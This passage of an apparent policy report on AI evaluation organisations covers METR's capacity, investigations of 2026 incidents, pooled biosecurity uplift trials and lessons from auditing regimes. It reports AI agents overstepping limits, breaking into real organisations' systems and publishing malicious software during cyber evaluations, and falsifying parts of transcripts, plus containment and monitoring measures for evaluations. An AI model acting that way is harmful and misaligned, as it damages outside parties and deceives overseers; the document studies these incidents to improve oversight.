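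METR told its supporters that the breadth and depth of the study let it state limits on the risk without the caveats of earlier projects. Another advantage of the format is that METR can repeat it on a schedule that does not depend on model release dates. A second exercise ran from August to October. METR has also studied one company, Anthropic, in more depth through a team embedded there.

### Investigating an incident

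Incident investigations start at short notice. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. On 28 July, METR published an outline of what independent investigations should cover. According to The Decoder, METR used the outline to ask companies to log such incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on an investigation, which began that evening.

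According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, external advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped to validate key findings and identify improvements, while METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour. Six of the seven questions for METR and Redwood covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour.

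METR's outline also included questions that the agreement did not cover. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced it. They could therefore reconstruct what the agents did and the reasons the agents gave, but could not explain why OpenAI had ended up with models that behaved this way. That explanation would probably be more useful to anyone deciding whether the next model will be safer.

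OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. They began with transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and raised questions about how it had assembled the data. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month, when it provided a much fuller set. They revised the report substantially each time. Until the third visit, for example, they thought a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages was the name of a project phase, when it was the name of an agent. They published the report on 26 August, four weeks after they started.

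The investigators also had to check the evidence. To test whether the fuller set of transcripts was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was small and easy to spot.

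The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, but could not run experiments on the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident. AI agents did much of the analysis and wrote more than a thousand pages. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators received $400,000 of free computing, or about $22,000 per investigator per day on site. An evaluation organisation that had to pay for this computing would need a very different budget from one that mainly pays salaries.

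### Running out of tasks and time

The problem METR had with Mythos 5 affects METR's whole suite. The 2026 revision increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks, and the rest were estimates. METR now warns that any time horizon above 16 hours is unreliable.

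Getting three successful attempts at each of the other 26 tasks would take at least 624 hours of skilled work. At the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first developer trial, this would cost about $94,000, so money alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Finding qualified people for such long tasks is presumably harder than finding the money, and it gets harder as the tasks get longer. METR estimates that time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, doubling the length of a suite's tasks keeps it useful for only about four more months.

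Some very long tasks are still easy to score. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch AI, agents have to recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and current agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. But METR found in its four-company study that agents do best where progress is easy to verify, and are much weaker where they need strategic judgement. A suite of tasks like MirrorCode's would therefore overstate what models can do in general. Open-ended challenges avoid this problem, but experienced people have to judge the results.

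Short deadlines further limit what METR can test. The process takes at least one or two weeks, and developers typically leave only days or a few weeks before a release. METR can run fewer tasks, as it did for Mythos 5, or leave a model out. After its May 2026 update, METR's time horizon page still lacked figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, and METR warns against treating the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

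### Tests that escape their limits

The most serious failures of 2026 affected people who had nothing to do with the tests. Irregular is a company that builds cybersecurity evaluations for AI developers. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations while working on Irregular's exercises. The models' task was to break into fictional targets. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

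In one incident, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's production data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, but neither company noticed any of them until July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and identified the three incidents the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected the intrusions.

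Anthropic had worked quickly and later had to correct its account. In September it reported a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It found these transcripts while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, largely because the models had written that they thought the systems were simulated. It now says it gave too much weight to what the models said they believed. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An evaluator that had accepted the first explanation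 might have fixed the network connection and not investigated further.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, which the company had fixed before Anthropic's disclosure. Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario in each of its three original incidents, so the two companies may mean different things by "scenario". Irregular says later public disclosures concerned the same underlying issue. When several developers use the same specialist, one mistake can affect all of their tests.

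AISI had a similar failure that July, although it had allowed internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. The behaviour began on 25 July, but nobody was monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped everything within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, partly because a volunteer maintaining a software project rejected an agent's malicious code.

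Faulty tasks contributed to the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents. Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible, Claude could not reach some of its fictional targets, and a mistake in AISI's prompt led some agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Checking that a task has a solution therefore protects outsiders as well as the accuracy of the score. This check is not enough by itself, because some of AISI's agents did things they were not permitted to do even when they had the instructions they needed.

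Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new conditions. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) asks evaluators working with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate their tests from the internet by default and verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape, under close supervision, and confirm that each challenge has a solution. The prompt should set limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing the environment, since the description may be false. During the run, a monitor should end any attempt that goes out of scope and alert a person.

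Most of this is work for engineers and security staff, and it has to fit into an already short schedule. Isolation also makes the test less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, and a model that cannot download ordinary tools may look weaker than it is. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time, and is building finer controls to give agents some of what they need without opening up the rest of the internet.

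## The case for pooling research operations, and the case against

When Active Site's trial ended, four people had spent more than a year learning to run one. In the essay for METR, Righetti argues for keeping such people together in permanent teams because of the state of biology benchmarks, the pace of model releases and the shortage of people who can run trials.

### Righetti's argument

Until recently, developers could help rule out risks by showing that a model scored below experts on biology benchmarks. Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks. A high score does not show how much a model would help a novice in a laboratory, so researchers have to watch people use the model to find out.

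Developers rarely have time for that before a release. Four frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows what a developer may manage instead. Before launching Beam, the company Reflection compared how well it and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Specialists listed 14 things that a plan would need in order to work. The study was small, the result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection's laboratory trials, which are for more capable models, were still at an early stage.

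Righetti's six-monthly trials would therefore run separately from releases, and each would cover several models. Developers would keep using benchmarks between trials. Righetti suggests that if decision-makers ever need constant evidence, a continuous trial could keep recruiting participants as new models come out.

Righetti considers the shortage of operations talent a bigger obstacle than money because Active Site's trial cost about as much as a leading benchmark. The same essay encourages readers to apply for jobs at Active Site.

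METR's experience suggests that money matters too. METR told donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By June, it had hired operations staff, including an experienced chief operating officer, and credited generous donors and strong interest from candidates. An organisation with money and a good reputation can apparently find such people, but a new one may have neither.

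The two shortages may also have a common cause. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that private companies spend too little on good benchmarks because much of the benefit goes to other people. Let $V(B)$ be the value to society of a benchmark with validity $B$, $I$ the investment in it, $C(I)$ the cost, and $\alpha$ the share of the value that the producer captures. The producer invests until

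$$\alpha V'(B)\frac{\partial B}{\partial I} = C'(I)$$

Society would do best with $\alpha$ equal to 1. In practice it is smaller, so the producer stops too early, though the model doesn't show by how much. The same reasoning applies to trials. Active Site's result was useful to all three companies whose models it tested, but none of them had much reason to pay for the whole trial. If funders pay for one trial at a time, few people will make a career of running them, so a lack of steady funding may explain part of the talent shortage.

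### When a release can be reversed

The six-monthly schedule works only if developers can meaningfully reverse their release decisions. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may then be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but accepts that the proposal also fails if too much harm could occur between trials or the next trial is too far away.

If trials start every six months, a model released just after one begins would not be tested until the next one starts, nearly six months later. That trial would run for eight weeks, so its last session would come about eight months after the release. Active Site published its paper six months after its last session. At that pace, the public would learn the result about 14 months after the release, although the researchers could warn the developer much sooner.

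The developer also needs working safeguards that it can tighten after a bad result. Without them, it could only withdraw the model or accept the risk. Righetti points out that the classifiers that block dangerous answers probably took teams of engineers months to build, and wants companies to have them ready before a trial shows that they are necessary.

### What a standing team could do better

A permanent team can spread its fixed costs by using the same tasks, laboratory and scoring system for many models. Practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed saw "huge economies of scale" in shared libraries of tasks. But organisations can share tasks without sharing staff, and the interviewees suggested that a consortium could contribute them. Software is also easy to share. METR has released Hawk, its platform for large-scale evaluations, and the users include at least one government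 unit. The case for a permanent team therefore has to rest on things that are harder to copy.

Pooling research operations could help teams build on each other's experience. Paskov and colleagues conclude that research teams repeatedly reinvent methods because the field's infrastructure is fragmented. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier uplift studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Three of them had 8, 10 and 30 participants, compared with Active Site's 153. The researchers used t-tests, Barnard's exact test, mixed-effects models and Bayesian models, and one study reported no statistical method. These differences make it hard to see a trend across the studies.

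Some lessons do pass from one organisation to another. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND reviewed the transcripts of participants in Active Site's trial. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to assemble them. A 2026 model recommended the right fragments. Since the novices failed partly because of bad advice, and not only for lack of manual skill, better chatbots might have helped them more, and the trial's reassuring result may already be out of date.

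The reanalysis needed only good records, not new laboratory time. But it can't show what novices would do with the better advice. A new team also can't learn from transcripts how to keep 150 people coming to a laboratory every day, because that kind of knowledge stays with the staff.

A standing team can also keep its laboratory, safety training and agreements with developers in place between trials. It may be able to amend a protocol its ethics board already knows, which should be quicker than submitting a new one. A standing pool of participants would be less useful, at least in biology, because people are no longer novices after eight weeks of laboratory work, so the team would have to keep recruiting new ones. Software developers can take part again, but in METR's second productivity study Becker and colleagues got different estimates for returning developers and new recruits, so a team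 should at least analyse the two groups separately.

Repeating a trial with the same tasks and thresholds should make it easier to see change over time. One interviewee warned Paskov and colleagues that this is very difficult even with the same participants, because six months later they will be more used to LLMs. A team could allow for this by having one group use the same older model in every round. METR's pilot comparing Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 had such a group. If a later round also had an Opus 4.6 group, an improvement in that group's results would suggest that people had become better at using AI, and the gap between the groups would measure the newer model's advantage. The developer would have to keep the old model available, and the extra group would cost money.

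Permanent teams might also keep good staff for longer. Two eight-week trials would take up 16 weeks of the year, and piloting, recruitment and analysis could fill much of the rest. METR recently gave full-time jobs to some of its strongest infrastructure contractors, which is consistent with this, but METR has plenty of other work. A team that only ran trials could lose its staff if a funder skipped one round.

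### A worked example

Righetti says that most of a trial's costs are fixed, but does not say how much. If $F$ is the fixed cost, $c$ the cost of adding a model and $n$ the number of models, then

$$\text{cost per model} = \frac{F}{n} + c$$

Only the $1.9 million below comes from Active Site's trial. The rest are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works:

- A trial that compared one model with the internet alone, with 75 people in each group, would also cost $1.9 million.
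- Each participant costs $6,000 in pay, materials and supervision, or $900,000 for 150 people. At $25 an hour, pay for 156 hours of sessions would be $3,900 of the $6,000.
- Setting up each model and supporting its use costs $50,000.
- The remaining $950,000 covers design, piloting, approvals, core staff and the laboratory, and does not change with the number of models or participants.

The saving depends on whether the models share participants. If everyone in the LLM group can use all three models, the participants are part of the fixed cost, so $F$ is $1.85 million and $c$ is $50,000. If each model has its own group, only the internet group is shared, so $F$ is $1.4 million and $c$ is $500,000.

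| | One model | Three models, one LLM group | Three models, separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Total cost | $1.9 million | $2.0 million | $2.9 million |
| Cost per model | $1.9 million | $0.67 million | $0.97 million |
| Separate result for each model | Yes | No | Yes |

Righetti's remark that adding a model is straightforward applies to the design in the middle column. Active Site used that design in its trial, with models from three companies in one group. It is enough to show what novices can do with the best AI available, but a developer deciding on safeguards for its own model needs the design in the last column. Sharing still halves the cost per model there, but that cost never falls below $500,000, however many models the team adds.

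A standing team would save more by repeating the trial. If it ran two rounds a year and split the $950,000 evenly between them, a round with three models in separate groups would cost about $2.4 million, or $0.81 million per model. Both rounds together would cost a little under $5 million a year.

These figures assume that 75 people per group are enough, which depends on the question. Righetti gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a finding that would matter for policy. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in Active Site's trial, about 63 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting that rise with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Detecting a doubling, to 13.2%, would take about 250 per group. A trial of three models would need 1,000 people and cost about $7.1 million, or $2.4 million per model. Correcting for three comparisons would add roughly 40% to each group.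 Such a trial would be expensive even with shared costs, and choosing tasks that more novices can finish, or scoring partial progress, would probably help more than sharing.

Benchmarks look cheaper on the same basis. Righetti's two examples are the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), at an estimated $0.4 million, and LAB-Bench, at $2.9 million. Spread over three models, and ignoring the small cost of each run, they cost $0.13 million and $0.97 million per model. Over ten models, they fall to $0.04 million and $0.29 million per model, while the trial with separate groups still costs $0.64 million.

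But few benchmarks stay useful for that many models, and Esposito and Zhang offer a reason. In their model, a question best distinguishes AI models when its difficulty is close to the best models' ability, and replacing it gets more expensive as models improve because fewer people can write a hard enough question. Their evidence that such people are scarce comes from micro1, a platform in the market for expert labour, which may have an interest in the conclusion. However, METR's difficulty in finding people to time its longest tasks also suggests scarcity. A trial is worth its higher price mainly when a benchmark can no longer be used to answer the question, as is already the case for studies of novices in a laboratory.

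### Whether access is the real obstacle

Operations staff are of little use to an evaluator that lacks access to the companies. Some time after METR's 2024 disclaimer about auditing, Beth Barnes acknowledged that METR could not promise thorough evaluations for all the leading companies at short notice. But Barnes thought that the companies' reluctance to give access and share information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity, especially for work that took little of METR's time, such as having a METR employee inside a company to observe how it worked.

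Companies have since given evaluators much more access. Four companies provided their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. A team of six from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

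Embedding people in AI companies has turned out to take a lot of labour. If all six METR people at Anthropic are technical, they make up nearly a quarter of METR's technical staff of 25. OpenAI also plans two assessments with METR. Staff capacity has become a more serious limit because access to companies has improved.

Outside evaluators' access is still far from complete. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's agreements fall short of its chief executive's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, and that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. At Anthropic, METR saw the evidence it needed but could not publish most of it. Anthropic said the information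 could help other AI developers move faster, and a larger operations team would not have removed that restriction.

Righetti and Barnes were probably each right about a different kind of study. A trial like Active Site's needs relatively little from a developer, mainly a version of the model without the usual filters and, ideally, a promise not to change it. The hard part is the recruitment and the laboratory work. An assessment of what AI agents do inside a company, however, cannot start without the company's permission. So a founder who plans to run trials can reasonably hire operations staff first, while one who plans to assess internal models should secure access before building a large team.

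### One organisation's mistakes

Pooling also carries a risk that the worked example leaves out. If one team designs all the trials, a badly chosen task or threshold affects every result. The team also has a reason to keep a flawed task, because changing it would make this year's results harder to compare with last year's. The incidents involving Irregular showed how one specialist's error can affect several developers. Esposito and Zhang add that whoever controls the benchmarks gains power over the public account of AI progress, and an organisation that ran all the trials would have the same power.

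Many evaluators oppose relying on a single body. More than 100 people, including a co-founder of Active Site and a member of METR's policy staff, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want each frontier developer to embed several evaluation organisations with different expertise and encourage those organisations to say where their conclusions differ. OpenAI's choice of four assessors partly does this, but the four are studying different questions and may rarely check each other's answers. Adding another organisation also gives less protection than it seems to if the organisations share an outlook.

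Duplication would be expensive for trials. On the assumptions above, a second team with its own tasks, laboratory and core staff would need another $950,000 before it recruited any participants. It would be cheaper to share the laboratory and its staff, and let independent scientists take turns designing the tasks and analysing the data. These scientists could catch a bad threshold or a mistaken analysis. They would be less likely to notice a problem with how the shared staff recruited or supervised participants, so another laboratory should still occasionally repeat an important trial.

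### AI agents as operations staff

Much of research operations is paperwork, scheduling and correspondence, and AI agents can increasingly do all three. If they soon do most of it, the shortage of operations staff that a pooled organisation is meant to address will disappear. An AI company employee interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using agents as stand-in participants in pilots. They could quickly expose tasks that break easily or have unintended shortcuts.

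Active Site's pilots show the limits of this idea. The researchers badly overestimated how many novices would manage the cloning task, and an agent with no hands-on lab experience would have been a poor guide to that number. Paskov and colleagues therefore treat simulated participants as a supplement to research with people. Agents also can't collect samples or notice that a participant is about to hurt themselves. There is a conflict of interest when a model helps run or score a study of its own abilities, and someone has to check its work.

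Automation would still weaken the financial case for pooling. If agents halved the $950,000 in the example, a trial of one model would cost about $1.4 million, and a trial of three in separate groups would cost about $0.81 million per model. Sharing would then save roughly $0.6 million per model, down from $0.9 million. A new organisation would be wise to keep its permanent staff small and choose people who can supervise a laboratory, deal with an ethics board and catch an agent's mistakes. It should be slower to hire for scheduling and data entry.

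### Whether the studies serve developers more than the public

Some campaigners who want governments to ban superintelligent AI think that evaluation does more harm than good. They argue that showing a model is dangerous achieves little unless the law requires the developer to act on it, and that the effort would be better spent campaigning for such a law. They also object that evaluation makes outsiders prove a model is dangerous, when the company should have to prove it is safe. In their view, donors and taxpayers are paying for testing that helps the company, and evaluators temper their criticism because they need the company to give them access again.

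Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too thinly staffed and too close to Anthropic to restrain it, and notes that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there. In Gyges's view, presenting METR as a check may even help Anthropic avoid real oversight. More operations staff would address only the concern about staffing.

The legal part of the argument is overstated. As Paskov and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, and laws in New York and California require developers to report their safety evaluations publicly. Legislators can also more easily require a test that somebody already knows how to run. But requiring developers to report a result is weaker than requiring them to act on it, and the campaigners are right that voluntary evaluation leaves the decision with the developer.

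Critics could object that pooled trials subsidise developers by giving them evidence about their own products. Righetti suggests that contributions from AI companies could pay for the trials. That would address the objection, but it would give the evaluators another reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Government institutes could run the trials instead, at the taxpayer's expense.

False reassurance is a more serious danger. Active Site's result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk, although the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate and the models have improved since. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they had seen the result and each other's forecasts. Such agreement is valuable if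 the result still holds but harmful otherwise. This is a good reason to repeat the trial and not to treat any single round as proof of safety.

The same forecasters also said they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found that LLMs made novices five times as successful. Righetti wants companies to decide which results would trigger stronger safeguards. A commissioner can ask a developer to put that decision in writing before the trial begins. If the developer cannot name any result that would change its plans, the critics are right about that trial, and the money would do more good elsewhere.

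## What older testing and auditing bodies show

Other industries have argued for decades about who should pay for a test, who should choose the tester and who should check the tester's work. Some of their arrangements failed badly, and economists have compared one alternative with the usual system in a randomised trial.

### Organisations that run studies

Drug companies hire contract research organisations, such as IQVIA and Parexel, to recruit patients, manage hospital sites and collect data. Because the company chooses and pays the contractor, the contractor has a reason to keep it happy. Regulators limit the harm from this conflict of interest. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can inspect the contractor and the trial sites, and its own statisticians examine the data before it approves a drug.

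Contractors can still get away with misconduct for years. In 2015 the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending about 700 generic products whose approval depended on studies by GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad. French inspectors had found that the company's staff manipulated heart recordings over at least five years. As in the incidents involving Irregular, one contractor's failings affected many clients.

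The division of labour would work well for AI too. A developer or funder could hire a specialist to run an uplift trial while keeping control of the scientific question. But no regulator examines the raw data from uplift trials as the FDA does for drug trials, so an AI contractor's mistakes would be more likely to go unnoticed.

Development economics offers a closer precedent for pooling research operations. The Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a network of professors who run randomised trials of social programmes. Its regional offices hire survey staff, deal with governments and manage fieldwork, while the professors choose the questions and analyse the results. Donors provide the money, and review boards choose among proposals. Journal referees check the work, and other researchers can reanalyse the published data. IDinsight,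 a nonprofit, works more like a consultancy, which governments and charities hire to evaluate their work.

Both now evaluate AI. In September 2025 J-PAL (2025) announced a £2.75 million alliance with IDinsight to study AI in Africa and Asia. Its backers include the British government and a Canadian public research funder. The alliance is part of a wider $7.5 million collaboration with Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, so some of the money for J-PAL's AI evaluations comes from a company that builds AI.

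J-PAL's *Project AI Evidence* (2025) offers up to $200,000 for a full trial and $75,000 for a pilot. The larger sum is about a tenth of what Active Site spent. J-PAL's researchers can often spend less because they study a programme that someone else already runs, whereas Active Site had to create its own laboratory. Applicants working in a country with a J-PAL office must explain why if they plan to use another host, partly so that J-PAL can learn how to make its offices more competitive. A pooled AI operations team could ask the same question of researchers who choose not to use it.

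*AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, examines how well randomised controlled trials (RCTs) suit AI. It reports that AI studies are on track to make up one in five trials in two large economics registries, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier. Their average planned length is 11.3 months, long enough for more than three generations of models. Shorter trials are possible. Researchers in Sierra Leone tested an AI tutor on over 1,700 students in eight weeks and found a large gain in mathematics.

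CGD's researchers also worry that the money will go to well-connected senior economists who know little about AI. J-PAL's programme is open mainly to its affiliates, researchers it has invited, and their students. This helps J-PAL control quality but makes it hard for a newcomer with the right technical skills to lead a project. To keep results useful for longer, CGD suggests publishing them before the paper is ready and adding a third group that uses a cheaper model, closer to what a government could afford for everyone.

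### The Gujarat audit experiment

The strongest evidence on how to pay assessors comes from J-PAL's network. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

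A plant could buy a report for $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the samples. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues designed a two-year experiment with the regulator to fix this, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left 240 under the old one.

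The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. Plants under the old system reported paying about $480 on average, and a proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800.
- Staff from engineering colleges measured the same pollutants again for a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.
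- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the rechecks got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter got $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Late in the second year, the researchers also rechecked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the rechecks found that 59% were over it. Auditors had also reported 73% of the plants as just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), while the rechecks found only 19% in that range. The auditors had apparently been making up numbers that would not attract attention.

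To measure the effect on honesty across all pollutants, the researchers compared the gap between audits and rechecks in the two groups:

$$\text{effect} = (A_T - B_T) - (A_C - B_C)$$

At plants under the old system, the share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit was 28.8 percentage points higher than the share that rechecks found within it. At plants under the new system, the gap was 5.4 points. The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by 23.4 points, or about 80%.

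In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution when the plant did not choose and pay them, so the difference was not due to better auditors. This suggests that ordinary professionals will report honestly under the right arrangement, which is encouraging for anyone designing an evaluation organisation.

Plants also polluted less under the new system, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was smaller and not statistically significant. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, which overstates the strength of the evidence on air. The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system.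 Limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers give good reasons to think that the extreme readings were real.

The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many of them still exceeded the limit. These plants had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Honest reports would probably have reduced pollution much less if nobody had acted on them.

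Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package, so the Gujarat experiment cannot show how much each contributed or whether one of them, such as central payment, would work alone. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that they helped, but all the auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant can bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody rechecks the readings, and rechecks do little if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to find work.

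In 2015 the regulator extended the reform across Gujarat, using software that assigns auditors at random so that no official can influence the choice. Doing the same for AI would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the experiment's first year, whereas only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and they specialise in different things. Rechecking also requires a result that two people can measure in the same way, and many judgements about AI can't be measured that way.

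### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. They used to sell their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they began to charge the companies and banks that issued the bonds. Under this issuer-pays arrangement, a bank could show a new security to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best grade.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up after the crash, reported in 2011 that credit rating agencies eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top rating in 2006. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that commercial pressure affected ratings. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team judged bundles of debt more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors.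 Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

The agencies' models also contributed to the failure of the mortgage ratings, because they underestimated the chance of house prices falling across the whole country at once. Ratings of ordinary company bonds were much more reliable under the same payment system, probably because the agencies had decades of defaults to learn from and did not depend heavily on any single issuer. Frontier AI looks more like the mortgage securities, because the product is new, its record is short, and losing one of a few large clients would matter to an evaluator.

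Reform was modest. Under a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general, the agencies began to require payment upfront, which made it less attractive for a bank to pay only for the rating it liked. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to some securities, much as in Gujarat, but the final law required only a study of the idea, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies. Charging investors instead also has problems, since ratings leak to people who have not paid, and investors may not want bonds they already own to be downgraded.

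### Inspecting the auditors

In the United States, a public company pays for its own financial audit, and its audit committee chooses the auditor. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress let companies keep paying their auditors but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors' work. The PCAOB is a nonprofit overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and funded by compulsory fees on public companies and brokers.

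The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have at least 100 public-company clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer. Unlike other American regulators, it must by law publish a report on each inspection. The main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. PCAOB (2026), its report on Deloitte, points out that such a finding does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong.

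Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report that the deficiency rate for the four largest firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% over the same years, which the firm credits to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), published on CLS Blue Sky Blog, former PCAOB lawyer George Kramer doubts that the firms deserve all the credit for their better results. He calculates a 1 in 6,000 chance that random variation explains Ernst & Young's latest improvement, and he suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed. The four firms' reports all had the same date in 2025, but the 2026 dates were spread over nine weeks, which might mean that some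 firms contested their results. The PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at Ernst & Young.

Kramer admits that this is speculation. The calculation rules out luck, but inspectors choose most audits by risk, so a change in how they choose could also change the rate. Two smaller firms improved too, BDO from 60% to 34% and Grant Thornton from 48% to 33%, so the trend can be explained without favouritism towards the biggest four. The drafts and any challenges are confidential by law, so the public cannot settle the matter.

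In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. Canadian Accountant reports that the PCAOB's budget was cut by 9% and the fee that funds it by 18.4%, to $306 million. Disciplinary actions fell from 51 in 2024 to 37 in 2025 and penalties halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Inspectors still find many faults outside the large firms. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports deficiencies in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined.

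*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. The PCAOB feature most worth copying is probably its duty to publish comparable results for each firm. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that an AI version should also have a budget and board protected from political change, and should let outsiders see which findings it dropped and why.

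### Testing products

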